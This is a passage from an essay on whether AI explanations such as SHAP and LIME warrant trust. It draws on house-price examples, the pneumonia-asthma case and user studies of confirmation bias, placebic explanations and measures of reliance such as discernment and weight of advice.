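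Lundberg and Lee's formula for the shares of a linear model does not include the starting amount, so changing that amount cannot change any share. The same is true of complicated models, because a SHAP share is an average of differences between the model's outputs with and without an input. If every output is $90,000 too high, the $90,000 cancels out of every difference.

A complete SHAP explanation also includes the model's average prediction, from which the shares are measured. A buyer who knew that the average local house sells for $190,000 would object to an average prediction of $280,000. This is a good check, but it compares the model's prices with actual sales and doesn't use the list of reasons.

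### Houses unlike the ones explained

The accurate model could also become the faulty one within a few years. If the market falls and every house sells for $90,000 less than before, the same formula will produce estimates that are $90,000 too high, while its explanations remain as sensible and faithful as ever. A held-out test on sales from before the fall would not reveal the error either.

Distance can cause the same sort of problem as time. For a 100 m² house 90 km from the city, the formula gives 150,000 + 200,000 − 360,000, or −$10,000. The explanation would read "far from a large city: −$220,000", and the buyer, who agrees that remote houses are cheaper, might find nothing wrong with it. In this case, the negative price reveals the mistake. At 80 km the formula gives $30,000, which is a possible price for a house, so the mistake would be easier to miss.

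Cloudera Fast Forward Labs praises linear formulas because a trend that holds for one case in such a formula must hold for all of them. That is also why this formula goes wrong. It keeps subtracting $4,000 per km at distances where real prices may no longer fall by that much.

### When a mismatch exposes a fault

The argument is much stronger in reverse, when an explanation clashes with what experts know. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large healthcare project in the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was for hospitals to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

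Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5. But the team had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

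Doctors would find this rule alarming because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their death rate.

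The team reasoned that the neural networks had surely also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not read the networks to find out what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safer than they were. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

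Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a popular method that is much harder to read. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, were getting earlier or more aggressive care.

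This is the best case for checking explanations against expectations, because an ordinary held-out test would have missed the fault. The patients in the test data had received the same special care, so a model that scored asthmatics as low risk was predicting their outcomes correctly. Caruana points out in slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that learning such patterns improves the model's score on the test set. He adds that the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The 90% I gave for passing a test therefore applies only if the test measures how well the model does the job the user has in mind.

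In this case, the matches with a doctor's expectations were weak evidence that the whole model was sound. The same readable model gave higher risk scores to patients who had cancer, a very high fever or very rapid breathing, as a doctor would expect. A doctor who had seen only those parts of the model would have found it sensible despite its asthma fault.

The surprise did not settle the matter by itself either, because someone had to know how hospitals treated asthmatics to see why the pattern existed and why it was dangerous to act on. Caruana and colleagues say that the terms for lung disease and chest pain, which are among their newer findings, need further investigation before anyone removes them. They also warn against reading the model's curves as causal, since adding or removing other inputs could change the curves.

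### When the surprise is true

A line in a model's explanation can look like a bug and still match a real pattern in the market. Suppose a buyer in Vancouver sees "house number ends in 4: −$6,800" in a price model's explanation. In *Superstition in the Housing Market*, Fortin, Hill and Huang (2012) studied almost 117,000 house sales in Greater Vancouver between 2000 and 2005. They found that in neighbourhoods with an above-average share of Chinese residents, houses with numbers ending in 4 sold for 2.2% less than houses with other numbers, and those ending in 8 sold for 2.5% more. In Mandarin and Cantonese, the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and "eight" sounds like a word for prosperity.

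For a $310,000 house, 2.2% is about $6,800, so the line could be right. A buyer who had never heard of the superstition might reject the model because of that line, while one who grew up with the superstition might trust the model more, though its accuracy would be the same in either case.

Doctors who remember the pneumonia case could make a similar mistake. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of dying were 22% lower for people with asthma. But *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which pooled 30 studies of COVID-19 patients, found no significant difference in mortality, though only 633 of its 21,309 patients had asthma. If a COVID-19 model gave people with asthma a lower risk, it might be reflecting a protective effect of asthma, an effect of their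 treatment or chance, and a doctor could not tell which just from finding the result surprising.

Sometimes the surprise is that an expected pattern is missing. In the illustrative table, the absence of the city effect cut the probability that the model is reliable to 20%, because I assumed that only 5 reliable models in 100 lack the effect. If 15 did, the probability would be 15 out of 35, or 43%, and the absence would be much weaker evidence against the model.

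In simulations by Wang and colleagues, explanations failed to match the true effects mainly because the inputs were correlated. For example, distance from the city and travel time to work tend to rise together. One accurate model of home prices might attribute most of the effect to distance, while another might attribute most of it to travel time and almost none to distance. A buyer who expects the explanation to show a distance effect would reject the second model for no good reason. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models, because disagreement among them is a sign that no single explanation is a safe guide to the real effects.

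Unwarranted distrust is also harmful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* notes that poor explanations can lead people to doubt outputs that would have helped them, and that an explanation can give people an excuse to discard advice they already disliked. For example, a seller who thinks a suggested price is too low will probably find something odd in the reasons given for it.

### Obvious and risky expectations

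A match is stronger evidence that a model is good when the expectation could easily have failed. Almost any model trained on house sales would probably match the expectation that houses near the city cost more. Someone who has read Fortin and colleagues could make a much riskier prediction, that a good model of the Vancouver market should price houses about 2% lower if their numbers end in 4 and about 2.5% higher if they end in 8, mainly in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents. A poor model is unlikely to get all of this right by luck.

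Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30 of the 100 reliable models show this pattern and only 3 of the 100 unreliable ones do.

| Expectation | Probability of reliability if it holds | Probability of reliability if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Being near the city raises the price | 54% | 20% |
| The detailed house-number pattern | 91% | 42% |

With these numbers, matching the risky expectation is about as much evidence for a model as passing the held-out test. Failing to match it is little evidence against the model, because a model can price 80% of houses to within 10% while ignoring an effect of 2%. The obvious expectation is mainly useful for catching bad models, and a match with it gives a buyer little reason for confidence.

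The 91% figure is based on the assumption that unreliable models rarely show the pattern, which may be wrong. If many of them are good models that have gone out of date or picked up a constant error, they will have learned the house-number effect as well as the reliable ones did. If 15 unreliable models show the pattern instead of 3, a match raises the probability that a model is reliable only to 67%. Comparing feature shares with even very precise expectations cannot distinguish the accurate price formula from the one that is $90,000 too high, because each feature has the same share in both.

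The buyer also has to form the expectation before seeing the explanation. After reading "house number ends in 4: −$6,800", many people could come up with a reason for it, but they could probably have done the same for a number ending in 7. An expectation formed afterwards cannot fail, so a match is very little evidence about the model.

Making a risky prediction takes knowledge, and house buyers who have that knowledge can usually check the model more directly. To predict the right dollar amount per kilometre, a buyer would need data on local sales, and could simply compare the model's prices with that data. Doctors deciding which pneumonia patients to send home can't always get the data they need. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data, so doctors can't withhold intensive care from asthmatics to find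 out how they would do without it. For that part of the decision, the doctors' own knowledge of the disease may be the best check they have on the model.

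## Why explanations that fit expectations convince people

An explanation that matches an obvious belief, such as that houses cost more near the city, should make a buyer only slightly more confident in the model. But it can make people much more confident than that. Researchers have proposed several reasons, some with far better evidence than others.

### Learning more from explanations that agree

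Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments, in which participants were paid based on their performance, to test whether this bias affects what people learn from AI explanations.

In the first, 607 laypeople played investors. In each round, an investor had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, including how patient, agreeable and competitive the borrower was. The investor could keep the money or lend it, which returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

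Each investor made ten loan decisions without help, then 20 with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw LIME explanations, which showed how much each of the borrower's traits counted for or against a prediction of repayment. Nobody learned how the loans turned out. The researchers inferred the investors' beliefs from how strongly each trait affected their decisions before and after the middle stage.

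According to the explanations, patience counted in favour of repayment and competitiveness against it, as the investors already tended to believe. After seeing the explanations, they gave patience 59% more weight than before and competitiveness 149% more, even when they no longer had the AI. At the start they had relied most on agreeableness, which hardly affected the model's predictions. They gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were on the screen, but went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone. The investors who saw only predictions made no significant lasting change to the weight they gave any trait.

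This selective learning made the investors worse at the task. In the last stage they made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. Part of the decline came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers, who repaid almost as often as the others (77.4% compared with 79.8%). When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, investors with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for investors without them. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so the investors with explanations were in effect counting it twice.

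Here, the explanations strengthened a belief investors held about borrowers, and that belief led them to follow the model less. The explanations did not increase trust in the model. Investors expected its predictions to be right about 71% of the time with or without explanations.

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Its 153 participants had worked in German real estate for an average of 13.8 years. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in the city, whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, they used sliders to set how many euros each of these features added to or took off the price, and rated how confident they were. In the main task, they priced eight other apartments with no aid, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP shares.

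Professionals who saw no aid or only predictions changed their slider settings by about €165 on average, and those who saw explanations changed them by €299. Bauer and colleagues then separated cases where the SHAP share and the professional's first estimate had the same sign from cases where they had opposite signs. They used a regression to estimate how much a professional's final setting rose for every extra €100 in the SHAP share.

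| Professional's first estimate | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates | €30 | €47 |
| Held with low confidence | €34 | €45 (difference not significant) |
| Held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

So when professionals were confident, an explanation that agreed with them had about three times the pull of one that disagreed.

Bauer and colleagues call this a bias because, they say, someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight either way. That is true only if the person already knows how reliable the model is. A professional who is sure that balconies add value, and sees a model subtract €300 for one, has some reason to doubt the model and so to learn less from it. Some of the difference in the bottom row may therefore be sensible, though the investors' double counting is harder to defend.

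The professionals also applied what they had learned from the explanations where it did not belong. At the end, they all made an unaided estimate for one apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. If the district had few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions and €4,752 for those who had seen neither. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had subtracted about €613 for a low Green share. The three groups' Chemnitz estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy, so carrying the pattern over did no measurable harm.

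Psychologists have documented confirmation bias in many settings, and there is some direct evidence that agreement raises trust in an AI system. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study in which mental-health professionals and students diagnosed a written case and then read an AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. But that study tested agreement with the system's answer, and findings about explanations are less consistent. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) examined whether people who saw conflicting explanations would pick out the parts that suited them. It found no strong evidence of this, because participants mostly kept to their first decision whatever explanation they saw.

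### When the output is a surprise

Agreeing with an AI can also stop people from reading its explanation properly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI suggested what they already thought was right. A buyer who had guessed about $310,000 for a house, close to the AI's estimate, may therefore barely look at the line "near a large city: +$100,000", let alone question it.

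In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, Riveiro and Thill (2021) showed 181 people a text classifier's outputs. Some explanations gave the reason for the output, and others gave the reason it was this output instead of another. The first kind suited people when the classifier did what they expected, but neither kind seemed adequate when it did not. In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, most participants wanted no explanation for an output they had expected. People thus seem most interested in explanations of unexpected outputs, which are also the hardest to explain well.

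Surprise can be useful if it leads people to notice a mistake. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI system's scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and in the statistical analysis, violated expectations accounted for the entire drop. But participants who saw explanations gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than those who did not.

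The finding about explanations comes from a direct comparison between groups. The role of expectations is less certain, because the team measured people's surprise but did not vary it independently. The team also made surprise central to its theory only after registering a different theory.

While these experiments are about whether a system's output fits expectations, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, varied whether its reasoning fits them. They showed 60 students a simulated classifier that labelled 40 photographs as cats or dogs and was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw highlights on the animal's eyes, ears or other distinctive features, some saw highlights on the background or on nondescript fur, and the rest saw none. Students who saw the odd highlights underestimated the classifier's accuracy,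 while those who saw the sensible ones rated it about the same as students who saw none.

In this experiment, then, an explanation that fitted expectations only avoided a penalty. One reason may be that anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could count the classifier's mistakes for themselves. A house buyer usually cannot count a system's mistakes, and may rely on the explanation more. Still, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a similar result, that moderately detailed explanations raised trust when a system's decisions violated users' expectations and had little effect when the decisions met them. A sensible explanation may therefore raise trust most when the user has doubts about the system.

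### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta.

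A likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Being able to name the parts may also make people feel they know how the device works. A feature attribution lists named parts with numbers attached, so a buyer who has read one may feel they know how the model prices houses, even though the list covers only one house.

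In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP. They showed participants 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default, and shaded each entry by how much it contributed to the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator watching, and 107 took part online on their own. At several points, participants rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others.

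| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The participants with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the online group answered 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. The online group was less sure of its understanding at the end than before it saw any explanations.

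The results in the table only partly replicate Rozenblit and Keil. Most of the drop in the online group's ratings came after people saw how badly they had done, which would lower almost anyone's confidence. Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only when a moderator was present. We also can't tell from the experiment how much SHAP contributed to the illusion, because every participant saw the explanations before taking the test. The online group already rated itself above the middle of the scale with no explanations.

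Outside AI, the illusion of explanatory depth is well replicated. Researchers have found it in novices, experts and children, and for topics as different as bicycles, tides and voting. They agree less about why people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that these ratings also fall when people explain an unrelated phenomenon. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

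### Reasons that carry no information

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. If the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

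Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content. For example, the app asked for the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although the mother disliked it.

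| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The differences are striking, but the groups were so small that the team described the results without testing them statistically. The placebic explanation also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give users the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Users had no reason to believe this promise on that basis, but some mentioned it when they explained their choice.

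*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, reports the opposite result. In their experiment, people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Those who saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not describe what the system had done, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. The evidence for a placebic effect on users of AI systems is therefore thin and conflicting. Whether or not the effect exists, Eiband and colleagues' suggestion to compare real explanations with placebic ones, as well as with none, is useful. Without that comparison, an experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

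### Detail as a sign of competence

People may also take the amount of information on a screen as a sign that the model behind it is good. "Trust junk" means displays that raise trust without helping anyone judge the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested such displays with a deliberately terrible model of who would pass the American bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

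The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and asked them to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. Another saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

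No participant worked out what the model was doing, but the people who saw everything agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also followed it more often when it was wrong. Their average trust rating was 25.3, against 16.8 for the group with the least information. Both groups with extra information rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9), but ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly.

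*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warned that more explanatory material might make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. The bar exam study fits that warning, but it does not isolate the effect of the amount of detail. An accuracy of 93.7% would reassure most people who did not know that 94.8% could be achieved trivially. The charts also showed grades and test scores, which people expect to predict exam results, so participants could easily imagine that the model used them. Some of the apparent effect of detail may therefore have come from how well the explanation fit participants' expectations.

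More detail does not always increase trust. Nourani and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by René Kizilcec in which people could lose trust in a system when its explanation had too little or too much detail. The kind of detail may matter more than the quantity. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged news articles for political bias with help from a language model, and found its explanations more persuasive when they pointed to explicit evidence in the article. Their confidence rose even when the model's label differed from the reference label. The trust-junk result comes from a single experiment, and nobody yet knows which parts of the display caused it.

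### Data scientists and other experts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools to look for common problems in a model, and surveyed 197. They concluded that even data scientists, who build models for a living, trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Chromik and colleagues, summarising the study, say that participants took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements rather than the careful analysis the tools' designers had hoped for.

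The estate professionals' knowledge of their subject did not prevent their uneven learning, which is a different mistake from misreading a chart. In both cases the experts' skill may even have made the explanation feel more familiar. But experience with AI does change how people respond to it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants who had used AI before were especially sceptical and reluctant to change their minds, whereas those without AI knowledge were easily swayed from a correct answer by a misleading suggestion. General scepticism is only a partial defence because it also makes people ignore an AI system when it is right.

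### When a feeling of clarity ends the search

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more general account of why feeling that one understands can be risky. Nguyen argues that nobody has time to investigate everything, so people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which give their followers an easy explanation for almost anything, and institutions that reduce complicated values to simple numbers.

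Nguyen's argument applies easily to AI explanations. A developer could exploit the feeling of clarity by building explanations out of the features users expect to see, and a fluent paragraph from a language model might produce that feeling without anyone intending to deceive. One result from the bar exam study is what we would expect if Nguyen is right. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 8 wrote that something important was missing, a larger share than in either of the other two groups. Those groups saw more material, but it left out the same crucial facts. This support is only indirect, because Correll and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt that things were clear.

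A good reply to Nguyen is that the feeling is often a fair guide, and people could hardly manage without it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so even scientists have to stop short of full understanding. The feeling also carries some information. Chromik and colleagues' participants overrated their understanding of the loan model, but they predicted its outputs better than chance. The students who saw sensible highlights on cats and dogs did not overrate the classifier compared with students who saw no highlights.

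*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) is less hopeful, arguing from experiments by Keil and colleagues that how well people think they understand something often differs from how well they do. But in those experiments, people misjudged their understanding most when it concerned mechanisms, which most people rarely have to explain. They did better on facts and procedures, where everyday life soon corrects mistakes such as misremembering how to cook pasta.

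The feeling is therefore likely to be most accurate when people regularly find out whether they were right. An estate agent who uses a model every day gets this practice by seeing what the houses sell for, but a buyer who reads one explanation before making an offer does not.

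## How to tell better judgement from mere confidence

After reading an explanation of a model's price estimates, one buyer may be better at spotting bad estimates, while another may only feel surer of all of them. Both could give the same answers on a questionnaire about trust. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know when the model was right and check whether each buyer followed its advice.

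### Trust ratings

Suppose buyers think there is a 60% chance that a model's price estimate is within 10% of the sale price, and explanations raise this to 75%. If the true figure is 80%, this 15-point rise in confidence brings the buyers closer to the truth. If it is 50%, they already trusted the model too much, and the same rise makes their judgement worse.

Most questionnaires don't allow even this comparison, because people rate their trust on a scale from, say, 1 to 7, and no level of accuracy corresponds to a 5. The three-step test of warrant avoids this problem by changing the model and checking whether the ratings change too.

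People's ratings of a system's accuracy can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to check a simulated system that marked objects in photographs with boxes. People who had to correct the boxes thought the system was less accurate than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. When the team repeated the experiment with a system that sorted texts by topic, people thought it got better over time, but it had not. A researcher who had added explanations halfway through the second task, without a comparison group, could easily have credited them with the apparent improvement.

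### Agreement and weight of advice

Researchers can ask people about trust, or they can count how often people's final answers match the model's. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how little this count reveals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 90 yes-or-no questions right, and someone follows it on 60 questions and overrules it on 30. That person scores 90 if the model was wrong on all 30 overruled questions, but only 30 if it was right on all of them.

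For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its estimate. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) For the buyer who guessed $250,000, saw the model's $310,000 and settled on $280,000, the weight is 30,000 ÷ 60,000, or 0.5. This weight of advice is the same whether the advice helped or hurt. If the house then sells for $310,000, the advice has reduced the buyer's error from $60,000 to $30,000. If it sells for $250,000, the buyer's first guess was exactly right and the advice has added an error of $30,000.

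The measure also gives odd results when the first guess is close to the model's estimate. If the model estimates $310,000, a buyer who moves to that figure from $309,000 has a weight of 1, the same as one who moves to it from $200,000. If the first guess equals the model's estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

Both measures become more useful if researchers calculate them separately for good and bad advice. The simplest case is a task with two possible answers, such as whether a house is overpriced. Let *a* be the rate at which people follow the model when it is right, and *b* the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Discernment is *a* − *b*, or how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice.

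If the model is right with probability *p*, then

decision accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The first term covers the cases where the model is right and the person follows it. The second covers the cases where the model is wrong and the person overrules it. If there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one means choosing the right one. With three or more, the person can reject one wrong answer and pick another, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

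Suppose an explanation raises *a* from 0.70 to 0.80 and *b* from 0.50 to 0.60. Discernment stays at 0.20, because people follow the model ten points more often whether it is right or wrong. The effect on their accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

| Model's accuracy (*p*) | Decision accuracy without the explanation | Decision accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
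| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

In general, if *a* and *b* both rise by an amount *d*, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will therefore improve their decisions in any experiment with a fairly good model, and a researcher who reports only accuracy may conclude that it improved their judgement. With the 80% model, an instruction to accept every answer would raise accuracy even further, to 0.80, but *b* would be 1 and nobody would catch any of the model's mistakes.

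Some discernment comes from people's own knowledge. Suppose someone ignores the model and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the model is right. This person will agree with 60% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which gives a discernment of 0.20. To credit an explanation with better judgement, researchers need to show that people who saw it had higher discernment than a group that saw the same advice without it.

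Researchers can learn more by asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

| First answer | Model's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
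| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

A good explanation should lead to more switching in the bottom row without causing more in the top row. The table leaves out cases where the person and the model agree from the start, because the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the model. This omission matters because an explanation may also discourage people from reconsidering a mistake they share with the model. Outside experiments, a house buyer will often see the model's price before making their own estimate, so they have no initial answer to switch from.

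*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task. It divides the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to recognise when to follow it. Simply making people more willing to follow the AI can reduce the first loss, but better judgement should reduce the second.

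### Advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all the quantities in the formula. In the study, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars each saw 16 listings from a German website and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had already determined the right answers. GPT-5.1, a language model, gave advice based on the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right for exactly 12 of each person's 16 cars.

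Half the participants saw short written explanations with the advice. Half of those with explanations and half of those without also saw two verdicts besides the overall one, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the specifications alone. The table divides the same 240 people in two ways, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two, with *p* = 0.75.

| | Followed right advice (*a*) | Followed wrong advice (*b*) | Discernment | Decision accuracy |
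|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points | 62.4% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points | 65.4% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points | 62.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points | 65.0% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about three points, and discernment seems to have risen a little as well. But Mishra and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The increase in following right advice was statistically significant, but the change in following wrong advice was not. Improved discernment would show up as a difference between these two changes, and that difference was not significant either. Each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the estimates of *b* are rough. The explanations may have improved people's judgement slightly, or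 they may only have made people more compliant.

Greater compliance with the model could by itself account for most of the gain in accuracy. If explanations had made people 4.7 points more likely to follow the model both when it was right and when it was wrong, accuracy would have risen by half of that, or about 2.4 points, because the model was right three-quarters of the time. If the model had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would not have improved accuracy.

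The separate verdicts are a clearer case of compliance. People who saw them followed both right and wrong advice more often, and both increases were significant. The effect came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, seeing the verdicts raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

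Agreement between the verdicts did not indicate accuracy in this study, because the team had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants had no way to discover this, because nobody told them the right answers as they went along. Agreement may well be a good sign in other systems. But both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, just as ten sensible lines in an explanation of a house price can all come from one faulty model.

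Overall, participants overruled the advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of the advice they overruled was right. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of it, but even the best group, which saw both explanations and separate verdicts, scored only 66.9%. A company that cared only about accuracy on these cars would do better to remove the person than to add explanations. If the person is there to catch the model's mistakes, they need to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and the experiment showed no clear improvement in that.

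### Explanations of court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, gives their average answers on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust in the process was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

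These changes are larger than any in the used-car experiment, but we can't calculate *a* or *b* from them because everyone imagined an unfavourable ruling and the press release mentions no variation in whether the ruling was correct. The drop in intention to appeal may have spared people a pointless appeal if the ruling was correct, or kept them from using the main remedy available to them if it was wrong.

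The researchers found that explanations raised trust mostly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. Respect alone is a good reason to explain rulings, since people who lose in court deserve to hear why, but a court can explain a wrong ruling as respectfully as a right one.

A follow-up study could give half the participants a ruling with a serious legal error and the other half a sound one. Explanations that help people judge the rulings should reduce appeals mainly against the sound one. If explanations reduced appeals against both equally, people would be more content with the court but no better at recognising its mistakes.

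### What the pooled studies found

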